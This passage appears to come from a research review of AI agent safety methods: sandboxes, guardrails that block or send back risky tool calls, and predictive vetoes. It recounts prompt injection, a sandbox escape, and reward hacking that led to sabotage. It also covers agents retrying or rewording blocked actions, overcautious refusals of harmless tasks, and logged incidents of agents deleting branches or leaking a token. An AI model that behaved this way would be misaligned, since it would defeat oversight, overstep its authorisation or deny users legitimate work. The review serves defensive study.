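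A developer also needs evidence before moving an agent up the ladder. Verma suggests checks at each step, such as a rising success rate in the sandbox and, at the end, one real request that runs correctly from start to finish. That request can show that the tools work together, but a single run is far too little evidence that the agent is safe. To be 95% confident that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 runs without any harm, and the result applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

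### The price of realism

A sandbox that resembles the real world usually needs more connections to it. Zhang and colleagues note that developers sometimes relax restrictions so that an agent's tools will work, that some sandbox software allows network access by default, and that several open-source training projects use no sandbox at all. Even a narrow opening can let an agent escape. OpenAI models escaped a sandbox in July 2026 through a flaw in software that stores code packages, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

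The ROME team removed tasks that depended on outside services, because request limits and blocked addresses made the rewards unreliable. It also discarded attempts spoiled by temporary service failures. Both choices make training more stable, and the first reduces the need for network access. But an agent trained this way gets little practice with services that fail or refuse requests, which it will certainly meet in use. Mock services can supply some of that practice, as in the customer-support system, which can simulate failures on demand.

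Looser rules in training may also leave the agent with bad habits, because the model being trained is the one later deployed. As the CoinRun experiment suggested, an agent trained only on disposable copies of databases may not learn to tell them from live ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related kind of carry-over. They trained Llama further on 100 documents, some of which contained background information like that in their prompts, and then on programming problems without that information. When 10% of the documents contained the information, the researchers saw no harmful actions. With larger shares and realistic wording, harmful actions appeared in every run in three of the four scenarios. Information from one stage of training can therefore affect behaviour in the next, although this experiment didn't test the model in deployment.

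Anthropic researchers report more direct evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and, when later used as a coding agent, also attempted sabotage, which the training had never rewarded. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problem persisted in agent tasks.

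One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that developers who loosen the rules during training should tell the agent they have done so. However, the evidence concerns cheating that earned a reward, and an agent that drops a copied table and then fails its task earns none.

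A sandbox can let a harmful action run without rewarding it. If the database agent deletes a table it needs, the tests fail and the agent learns from the result. Copying the customer list doesn't make any test fail, so the scoring also has to cover side effects. The server in *Sleep-Time Training* records every change, and a grader could use such a record to withhold reward from attempts that changed things unrelated to the task.

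Mining cryptocurrency would leave no trace in those records, because it changes nothing in the mock services. To penalize it, the training system would also need data from the firewall and the processors. The ROME team matched firewall alerts to individual attempts afterward, and a training system could do this automatically and withhold the reward. As with other penalties, though, the agent might learn to avoid triggering alerts rather than to stop mining.

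## Guardrails that send a risky plan back for revision

Outside a sandbox, a guardrail has to stop harmful steps before they run, and many of these steps occur in otherwise harmless tasks. In one test case in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, a user asked an agent to test a new aircraft design in a wind tunnel. An attacker had added text to the request that told the agent to inspect a payload with a tool called PayloadTampering and to use no other tool. This is called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read.

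The agent followed the planted text and proposed to use the payload tool. One guardrail, a language model without special training, rejected the proposal. The agent said it could not comply and stopped, so the attack failed but the user got no wind-tunnel test. Another guardrail responded to the same proposal by saying that the inspection had nothing to do with the user's request and telling the agent to update its plan. The agent switched to a flight simulator, the guardrail let the call run, and one more tool call completed the task.

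Refusal therefore made the user lose the whole task because of one bad step. It also lets an attacker who only wants to stop the work do so by planting a single sentence.

### Proceed, update or refuse

*ToolSafe* (2026) had already replaced termination with feedback to the agent, but its feedback was mostly a general hint to try safer tools. The newer framework, TRIAD, uses a guard model called Tri-Guard that gives one of three answers and explains it. Each step works as follows:

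1. The agent writes a short plan and a tool call, which does not run yet.
2. Tri-Guard reads the user's task, the history so far, the proposal and the list of available tools. It analyses what the user wants, how the agent reasoned, what the call would do, whether the call serves the task, and whether anyone has planted instructions.
3. If the answer is "proceed", the call runs. If it is "refuse", the agent has to explain in plain text why it can't help, and the task ends. If it is "update", the agent reads the analysis and makes a new proposal, which Tri-Guard checks again.
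4. If Tri-Guard has answered "update" three times at the same step, the run ends without executing the action.

The guardrail's analysis leaves the agent's context once the agent settles on an action, but the planted text stays in the history and can mislead the agent again at the next step.

To train Tri-Guard, the researchers collected 5,288 tasks from existing safety benchmarks and had agents carry them out with tools. They labelled runs that stayed on a harmless task "proceed", runs in which an agent obeyed planted instructions "update", and runs on requests that were harmful from the start "refuse". A larger model, GPT-5.4, then wrote an analysis and a decision for each run, and the researchers discarded outputs whose decision contradicted the label. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to imitate the rest.

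Every "update" example thus involves an attacker. Tri-Guard's training data has no examples of correcting an agent that makes a mistake by itself, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted a database.

### Results against yes-or-no guardrails

The main test, Agent Security Bench, combines 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions, which gives 2,040 cases. The attacker's instruction appears either in the user's request or in a tool's reply. Across four agents and both positions, TRIAD reduced the share of successful attacks from 74.45% to 10.42%. The share of completed user tasks rose from 28.45% to 68.60%, because a hijacked agent usually neglects the task it was given.

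The next table compares guardrails for one agent, Qwen3-32B, when the planted text is in a tool's reply. TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, scores each tool call and turns the score into a yes-or-no verdict.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.49% | 1.57% | 0.34% |
| TS-Guard in its own framework | 10.15% | 15.96% | 51.37% |
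| TS-Guard in TRIAD | 4.24% | 0.59% | 94.63% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B in TRIAD | 4.75% | 4.80% | 88.65% |
| Tri-Guard in TRIAD | 6.05% | 61.59% | 13.90% |

The last three rows use the same loop, so a chance to revise is not enough by itself. Guard models that had not learned the three answers could only flag an action, so the agent had to decide whether to revise its plan or give up. With TS-Guard, the agent nearly always gave up. The untrained Qwen model could answer "update" but tended to refuse as soon as it noticed a threat.

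Tri-Guard refuses less often than the untrained model, but it also lets more attacks succeed. Averaged over the four agents, 13.04% of attacks in the user's request succeeded with Tri-Guard, compared with 5.56% with the untrained model. In the worst combination of agent and attack wording, the figure was 23.77%. If a single hijacked call could destroy the only copy of a database, the untrained model is the better choice because it refuses more, even though agents complete far less work with it.

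Giving the guardrail three possible answers also doesn't eliminate needless refusals. On a second benchmark, AgentHarm, agents with Tri-Guard refused between 12.5% and 19.3% of harmless tasks, whereas unguarded agents refused at most 4%. The checks lengthened Qwen3-32B's average step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

A good yes-or-no guardrail can do much better than those in the table. *StepGuard* reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on two other benchmarks and lowered the amount of useful work by only 2.8 percentage points. The agents and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of TRIAD's advantage comes from being compared with weak guardrails. Even so, *StepGuard* acknowledges that a deployed guardrail needs a policy for revising the actions it blocks.

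### Intervening while there is still a way out

Tri-Guard judges a proposal by reading it, but some actions look harmless and are dangerous only because they make later harm unavoidable. For example, the database agent might delete an old backup to free disk space. This does no immediate harm, but if the next step of the repair corrupts the live tables, the agent can't restore them.

ReGuard, the guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery*, addresses this by treating safety as a problem of control over time. The designer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a situation z is then

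V(z) = the highest value, over all possible policies, of the smallest ℓ(s) the agent will ever reach.

A negative V(z) means that failure is unavoidable. Q(z, a) is the corresponding value if the agent first takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. ReGuard lets the action run if Q(z, a) is above zero and otherwise replaces it with a recovery action chosen for a high Q.

For example, a shopping agent might have a budget of $50 and a cart worth $80, with time to remove two more items. Only the total at checkout counts. The cart contains items priced at $20, $15, $15, $10, $10, $5 and $5. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the total falls to $75, and the best second removal lowers it only to $55. That is $5 over budget, so the first removal has a value of −5. Removing the $20 item first allows a final total of $45, which is $5 under budget, for a value of +5. A guardrail that checks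 only whether the next action causes a failure would allow both.

A shield makes a similar calculation from a model of the environment. ReGuard instead learns its values by trial and error in a simulator, from text descriptions of each situation. Its learning target for an action that leads to state s′ and situation z′ is

(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ × the smaller of ℓ(s′) and the highest Q(z′, a′).

This target takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards as ordinary Q-learning does, so the value of a run depends on its worst moment. Later gains, such as reaching the goal, therefore cannot make up for a crash.

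In the driving test, a language model steered a simulated car around obstacles by choosing left, straight or right. Each guardrail first drove the car by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal guardrail that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted version trained on the ideal guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
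| Short-sighted version trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The researchers call the fourth version "realistic" because a designer rarely has an ideal guardrail to learn from. ReGuard's large lead over it shows that training on real consequences helps. But the second row shows that a model can also learn to steer well one action at a time if its teacher already has access to the consequences, whereas the realistic version lacked a judge that could predict crashes.

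Looking ahead mattered more when the guardrails monitored another driver and intervened only when needed. The researchers trained a monitor to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash, and paired it with the good short-sighted driver from the second row. This pairing barely improved on the unguarded car, because the car often had no room left to steer away when the alarm came. ReGuard learned its alarms and recovery actions together, so it intervened while recovery was still possible. A third arrangement stopped the simulation at each alarm. It had the fewest failures, but the car reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail, and a real car at speed can't stop instantly.

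ReGuard still overestimates its ability to recover. It recognised the danger in only 56% of the proposed actions from which it would have failed to recover.

The researchers also tested ReGuard on a simulated shopping site, where the agent had a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight starting situations, as did GPT-4o, a far larger model. The small model the researchers built ReGuard from met it in five. With eight cases, a difference of two could easily be chance.

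In another driving test, ReGuard could only advise. A second language model played a human driver, and ReGuard warned it in writing when its intended move looked dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. They fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, with a driver who listened only to urgent advice, although ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the safe move in capital letters. ReGuard's prompt included the correct move, so the test measured persuasion more than judgement. A designer has to choose between giving an agent a forecast as advice and using it as a veto, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests that choice directly.

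The method needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, and the learned guardrail covers only the kind of harm it was trained on. For the database agent, a sandboxed copy of the database could show whether the data was still recoverable after each action, but not whether people outside the sandbox were harmed.

### Who should write the safer version

ReGuard replaces a bad action itself, while Tri-Guard leaves the correction to the agent. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared the two approaches on written answers. They scored 4,276 answers from four models on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. They then made up to three attempts to repair each of the 426 answers that scored below 7 out of 10 overall. The original answers averaged 4.70 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

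| Remedy | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on five fixable qualities | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and try again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| A separate safety model rewrites the answer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| The original model revises it with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

Rewritten answers passed almost every time, but they were 22.3% less useful and strayed further from the originals in meaning. The rewriting model had instructions to satisfy the same eight qualities that the evaluation measured, which may partly explain its high pass rate. The original model kept its answers useful, but feedback helped it less than the first column suggests. On the five fixable qualities, it did only 6.8 points better than a model that tried again without knowing what was wrong. Of the 169 answers that still failed after revision, 21 had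 become worse.

For tool calls, Verma and colleagues gave the four models 400 scenarios each, such as changing file permissions or moving money. Without a guardrail, the models avoided unsafe tool calls in 89.4% of runs. Checking each call before execution raised this to 92.3%, and letting the agent revise blocked plans raised it to 92.9%. Task completion stayed at about 70% to 71% throughout. (A chart caption in the paper gives 34% to 38%, but that range is also nearly flat.)

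Most of the safety gain therefore came from the check. Revision added 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The agents made only 31 revisions in 1,600 runs, too few to change the totals much. Unsafe calls fell from 21.5% to 10.5% of runs in file and database tasks, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration.

The experiment did not include a guardrail that rewrites the tool call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds one for simulated customer service, with company rules written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. If a customer has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the program can look for a permitted amount, such as 40, and prove that the rules allow it. The designer has to specify which changes preserve the customer's intention.

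The researchers ran this search on 1,613 recorded denials. Only 252 came from a wrong value in the call, and the program found a permitted replacement for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the replacement directed a refund to the original payment method. Most of the other denials couldn't be fixed by rewriting the call, because the agent first needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval, or shouldn't have made a call at all. The agents never received these repairs, so the study doesn't show whether the repairs would have helped them complete more tasks.

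A guardrail could safely redirect the database agent's command from the live server to a copy, because only one value has to change and the correct value is known. If the agent has chosen the wrong way to fix the problem, rewriting the plan would require knowledge of database repair, and the agent is usually better able than the guardrail to find another plan.

### How many attempts to allow

An agent that may revise its plan could do so forever, so designers limit the number of retries. TRIAD's limit of three updates per step was rarely a constraint. Of 1,885 updates, 93.4% led to a clear "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and 2.5% ended at the limit.

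*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a similar retry budget on 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions and a hidden hazard. In one, the agent had to clear a user's YouTube history from a browser that also contained other history the user would want to keep. The guardrail could reject a proposal and explain why, and the agent could retry up to twice. If the guardrail rejected all three proposals, the run ended and counted as a failure.

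| Outcome in 45 tasks | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Task completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Run ended after the retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. A larger budget might have let that run succeed, but it would not have helped with the 15 runs that still did damage, because the guardrail approved the harmful actions. In a separate test, the guardrail had judged 79.9% of actions correctly, but it did much worse on actions from these tasks, where the danger depended on details of the files and settings.

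A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a budget trades off. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly blocks 20% of harmless proposals and wrongly allows 10% of dangerous ones, and that its errors are independent across attempts.

| Proposals allowed | Harmless plan never gets through | Dangerous plan gets through at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |
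| 10 | almost 0% | 65.1% |

The first retry gets most of the wrongly blocked harmless plans approved. Later retries recover few more, but each gives a persistent agent another chance to get a dangerous plan past the guardrail. The table assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent, which real errors are not. If a guardrail judges the same action the same way every time, an agent gains nothing by resubmitting it. But an agent that uses the feedback to disguise its plan could succeed more often than the table indicates.

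Some agents keep trying after they are blocked. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under strict system restrictions. Runs that hit a block on network access averaged 10.5 denials, mostly because the agents kept trying, whereas runs that lacked a system privilege averaged 1.4. The retry budgets in TRIAD and OSGuard might not contain such an agent, because they reset at every step. The agent could take one harmless step and return to the blocked plan with a full set of retries. A designer can prevent this by also counting denials over the whole run.

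### Rewording a bad action instead of dropping it

If a guardrail gives a reason for rejecting a plan, the agent may remove the wording that triggered the rejection and keep the harmful action. A refusal without a reason would give the agent less information about what to reword.

The available evidence is mostly against this objection. In the 31 revisions that Verma and colleagues recorded, no agent switched to a different unsafe call. This is weak evidence, since zero cases out of 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Sankar and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they told some agents which rule they had broken and others only that the call had not run. Blocked calls fell from 983 without an explanation to 719 with one. Agents that got an explanation also more often met the missing requirement and then repeated the call legitimately, in 9.1% of denied actions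 compared with 5.5%. Agents that didn't know what was wrong tended to send the same call again.

Most agents also accept a refusal when it blocks their only route. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents behind an enforced gate stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs where it blocked their path. In separate tasks involving destructive actions, one agent sent seven requests in different forms, but they did no damage because the gate denied them all.

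*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of a denial strongly affects whether agents drop a forbidden goal or reach it another way, and that leaving out advice meant for technical faults prevents most such detours. A useful objection should therefore name the forbidden result and suggest an alternative only if it avoids that result. Tri-Guard's reply in the wind-tunnel case did this by directing the agent back to the user's own task.

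TRIAD's results don't answer this question. More attacks succeeded with Tri-Guard than with the guard model that usually refused, but TRIAD doesn't report how many of those attacks succeeded after an "update". Some may have succeeded through reworded actions, and others may have passed the first check.

The danger also depends on what the guardrail examines. Tri-Guard reads the agent's plan and reasoning, so a more convincing explanation could change its verdict. The Lean guardrail checks the company's records to see whether the order belongs to the customer and whether the customer has confirmed the change. An agent can't alter those facts by describing its action differently. This kind of check works only for written rules and facts the system can look up. In the experiments, another language model supplied the customer's confirmations, sometimes wrongly.

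All these experiments left the agent's model unchanged, so they show how agents respond to feedback within a run, but not what an agent would learn if developers trained it on such runs. The results on modified actions give reason for concern, because training that rewards completed tasks would reinforce any revision that got past the guardrail, whether it removed the harm or only concealed it.

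## Advice or veto: a test of guardrails that predict consequences

A guardrail that judges a plan by how it looks can miss harm that comes later, as when the database agent deletes an old backup it will need. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent has to get a Python project running. The agent might change the computer's system-wide version of Python, which fixes the project but breaks other software, and the only remedy may be to reinstall the system.

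A predictive guardrail is meant to catch such actions by forecasting where they lead. The forecast comes from a world model, often a language model that takes the situation, the proposed action and the safety rules as input and describes the likely outcome. *SafeMCP* (2026) withholds tools that are predicted to lead to an unsafe state, and blocks hazardous calls as a fallback. *JANUS* (2026) trains a single model to identify current risks and predict later ones.

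In November 2026, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues tested how much such forecasts help, and how binding they should be, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

### Three ways to use a forecast

The study's three settings would treat the deletion of the old backup as follows:

- With no prediction, the deletion runs unless the environment's ordinary permissions forbid it.
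- With advice, the agent may ask the world model about the deletion first, but it can ignore the answer.
- With a veto, the world model checks the deletion before it can run. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets the reasons and has to propose something else, which the world model checks again.

The agent has to request the advice and can ignore it, while the veto's check is automatic and its result is binding. The study has no setting in which the agent always sees the forecast but may ignore it. In the *ProbGuard* experiment, a household robot received warnings without asking, and a warning worked better than a stop at a looser threshold. The new study therefore doesn't show that advice is useless in general.

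Four models took turns as the agent: GPT-5.6-Terra, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. In the main comparison, each also served as its own world model.

The office-type tasks come from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Every request is legitimate, but the agent may use a tool it shouldn't, open the wrong record or pass on private information. The tasks include plausible decoys. The safety score, out of 100, falls with each violation, up to a limit. The completion score gives partial credit.

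The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks. The simulator checks each precaution at the relevant moment. For example, the agent has to wipe a dirty plate before putting an apple on it.

### Office tasks: the veto helped and advice mostly did not

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
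|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

The veto raised the safety score of all four agents, but its effect on completion varied. GLM's completion fell by more than eight points, while Gemini's did not fall. Advice raised safety for two agents and lowered it for the other two.

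Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues also paired the Qwen agent with two other world models and measured a new baseline each time. The three baseline scores, without any prediction, were 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79, so a gap of two points could be chance. Advice lowered Qwen's safety in all three comparisons, by 3.41 to 5.90 points, which makes that effect more credible. The veto raised safety each time, by 2.73 to 8.29 points.

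The paper's title makes the veto look worse than these numbers do. Liu and colleagues' overall score multiplies safety by a weighted sum in which completion counts most, so an agent can't score well by being safe but useless. If we roughly approximate that score by multiplying the two averages in the table, every agent scores higher with the veto than with no prediction. Qwen rises from 64.2 to 70.1, and the others gain about two points each. With advice, three of the four agents score lower than with no prediction.

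Agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of office runs. After asking, they usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one never exceeded 20%. The paper also traces three cases in which an agent had already prepared an action, received a forecast of zero risk and treated it as confirmation. In one of these cases, the agent filed a compliance report, and the audit then recorded an access-rule violation.

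Better forecasts might not solve this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment, so the forecasts could not be wrong. They measured success rather than safety, in games, navigation and robot manipulation. Six of nine models, all now old, succeeded less often with the copy than without it. Some repeated simulations without making progress, and requiring them to simulate every action made the results worse.

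Advice can work in other forms. Dai and Wang derived written rules from past failures, and these rules greatly reduced abnormal behaviour. The rules were in the agent's instructions from the start, so the agent never had to decide whether to consult them.

### Household tasks: effects in both directions

A run counts as a safe success here if the agent finished the task and the simulator confirmed every safety condition that applied.

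| Agent | Task success: no prediction | Task success: advice | Task success: veto | Safe success: no prediction | Safe success: advice | Safe success: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.64% | 77.64% | 77.64% | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.18% | 96.80% | 92.55% | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.68% | 96.64% | 94.23% | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
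| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.50% | 95.00% | 94.00% | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

The advice columns are weak evidence about the effect of advice, because the agents hardly ever asked for it. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower in the advice setting. Forecasts can't have caused this, so either the offer of a forecasting tool changed the agent's behaviour or gaps of this size arise by chance.

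With the veto, Gemini's safe success rate rose by 12.6 percentage points and GLM's fell by 7.1. Even Gemini's gain is doubtful, because its percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without prediction and 31 in 94 with the veto. If those counts are right, the veto produced no additional safe successes, and the rate rose because far fewer runs were scored. The two rates may also not cover the same tasks.

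One traced run shows how a veto can fail. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but that strip can't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because careful pouring could manage the hazard. The agent poured with the strip still live, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

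The hazard was the same in both proposals. The guardrail first required something impossible, then accepted the original action when the agent proposed it again without meeting that requirement.

### What the forecasts cost

| Average tokens per task | Office | Household |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Advice | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Veto | 850,448 | 140,806 |

The veto used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions on office tasks, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks. The world model processes the history and safety rules again for each check, and each rejection makes the agent plan again, which triggers another check. Advice used almost no extra tokens on household tasks because the agents so rarely requested it.

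Strict checking can add less overhead than forecasting does. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, forecasting with a large language model raised token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task and roughly tripled the delay. *StepGuard*, which also checks every tool call but judges it without a separate forecast, needs about 0.6 seconds per call, which comes to 7.24% of the time an average task takes.

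Whether a check is worth running depends on what it protects. The earlier example put the harm of losing the database at 990 on the live server and 10 in a sandbox. Suppose a check adds a burden of 1 on the same scale and never wrongly blocks an action. It is worth running on the live server if it prevents a loss in at least about one case in a thousand, while in the sandbox it would have to prevent a loss in one case in ten. A designer could therefore reserve resource-intensive forecasts for actions that are hard to undo.

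### Forecasts that miss risks

To test the forecasts separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked them whether a particular later action would break a safety rule. That action was up to six actions ahead in office tasks, counting the current one, and up to three in household tasks.

Many models had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, which is possible because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 90% accurate but catches none of them. Several models also became much worse at detecting risks beyond the current action, while their accuracy barely changed. The decline varied between models and was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it judged later steps directly.

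The test is somewhat harder than a guardrail's actual job. To predict whether the fourth action will be harmful, a model also has to predict what the agent will do before then. A guardrail evaluating the deletion of a backup only has to predict that nobody could restore the live tables if the agent later corrupted them, not whether the agent will corrupt them.

### Safer scores from corrupted forecasts

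In the most revealing experiments, the researchers kept the veto but changed the forecast. In some versions, they removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. In another, they reversed the forecast, so that actions the world model rated safe counted as risky, and vice versa. In the last, the system tried each action in a separate sandbox and reported the actual result.

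| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal veto | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Veto with unrelated text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Veto with reversed forecast | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Veto based on a sandbox trial | 84.71 | 78.30 |

The agent was safest by this measure when the forecast was reversed, but it also completed almost nothing. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed forecast blocks most of them, and an agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule. With the reversed forecast, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.70 for completion. Liu and colleagues had already found that violations increase with the number of actions an agent executes.

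When the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, they left the world model's verdict in place, so the guardrail still had a real forecast to act on. The experiment shows that an objection could make Qwen safer even if Qwen didn't understand it. Qwen did need the explanation to get its work done, since completion fell by more than ten points without it. This fits the earlier evidence that reasons help an agent find an acceptable route after a denial. However, removing, garbling or replacing the explanation made Gemini both less safe and less productive.

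A predictive guardrail may thus help for reasons largely unrelated to its forecasts. It stops some actions, makes the agent reconsider others, and reduces how much the agent does overall. The study lacks a useful control, a guardrail that blocks actions at random as often as the real one does. If that control had raised safety and lowered task completion as much as the real guardrail did, the forecasts would have contributed nothing.

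The sandbox trials removed forecasting errors about the immediate result of an action, but violations remained. Compared with an ordinary forecast, safety was no better for Qwen and GLM, but for Gemini it rose from 72.20 to 82.38, with slightly higher completion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't use the evidence in later decisions. Some violations could also be due to the limits of the trials, because each trial shows only the result of one action, judged by whichever safety checks are available. Deleting the backup would pass such a trial, since nothing is lost until the live tables fail.

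### Why DreamGuard's results look better

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better trade-off for another predictive guardrail with a veto. The guardrail's world model predicts numbers instead of writing text. A language model converts each observation and action into numbers, and a small neural network uses them to update a fixed-size summary of the run. The network predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, then calculates one score for immediate harm and another for gradual drift towards harm. During training, the target for the drift score is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before.

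DreamGuard then chooses between three decisions:

- Block, if the score for immediate harm reaches a threshold.
- Hold, if a combination of that score and recent drift scores reaches a separate threshold.
- Pass, in all other cases.

DreamGuard issues a hold when the evidence is weaker or has built up over several steps. Both a block and a hold interrupt the run before the action executes, and DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action. It takes about 25 milliseconds per decision on average, whereas SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests.

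To set the thresholds, the researchers took the highest score from each safe run in a set and chose a value that only a certain share of those runs would reach. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. This controls false alarms only on similar runs. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs from the benchmark used to set them, but in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe runs from three other benchmarks.

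Most of DreamGuard's results come from recorded runs, where the agent can't react to the guardrail. Interrupting an unsafe run at any point counts as a success, even if the step it interrupted was harmless. In one benchmark, a version without the running summary interrupted 100% of the unsafe runs, but also 73.7% of the safe ones.

The live test is more informative but small. An agent running GPT-5.1 attempted 100 cases with imitation tools and at most six steps each.

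| Guardrail in the live test | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

With DreamGuard, the agent avoided harm in 26 more cases than with no guardrail and completed only two fewer harmless tasks. But this test measures completion only on harmless cases, which are separate from the unsafe ones, so stopping the agent in an unsafe case doesn't lower its completion score. In Liu and colleagues' office tasks, every request is legitimate and contains traps, so a guardrail that stops the agent to prevent harm also keeps it from finishing the task. The live test also left more room for improvement, since the unguarded agent handled only 19% of unsafe cases safely.

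SafePred's results depend heavily on the test. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, it raised compliance with safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6% on web tasks with planted instructions, and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model that attackers often diverted from its task, so a guardrail that restored the original goal improved both figures. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is much weaker, because the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of the 44 tasks chosen for long-term risks, which left only three for the guardrail to improve.

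Some of DreamGuard's advantage may still be real. Lin and colleagues trained their world model on steps people labelled as harmful, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly used general-purpose models without such training. Running DreamGuard on the office tasks would show how much of the advantage remains when stopping the agent has a downside.

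## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of approval prompts

If a guardrail in a commercial product interrupts too often, users can switch it off. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

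Users approve 97% of the commands in Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic worries about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate would be fine if users read every prompt and 97% of the commands were harmless. When Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, but this comparison is only suggestive because people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

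Asking users to approve nearly everything gave little protection, because many of them got rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent incidents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

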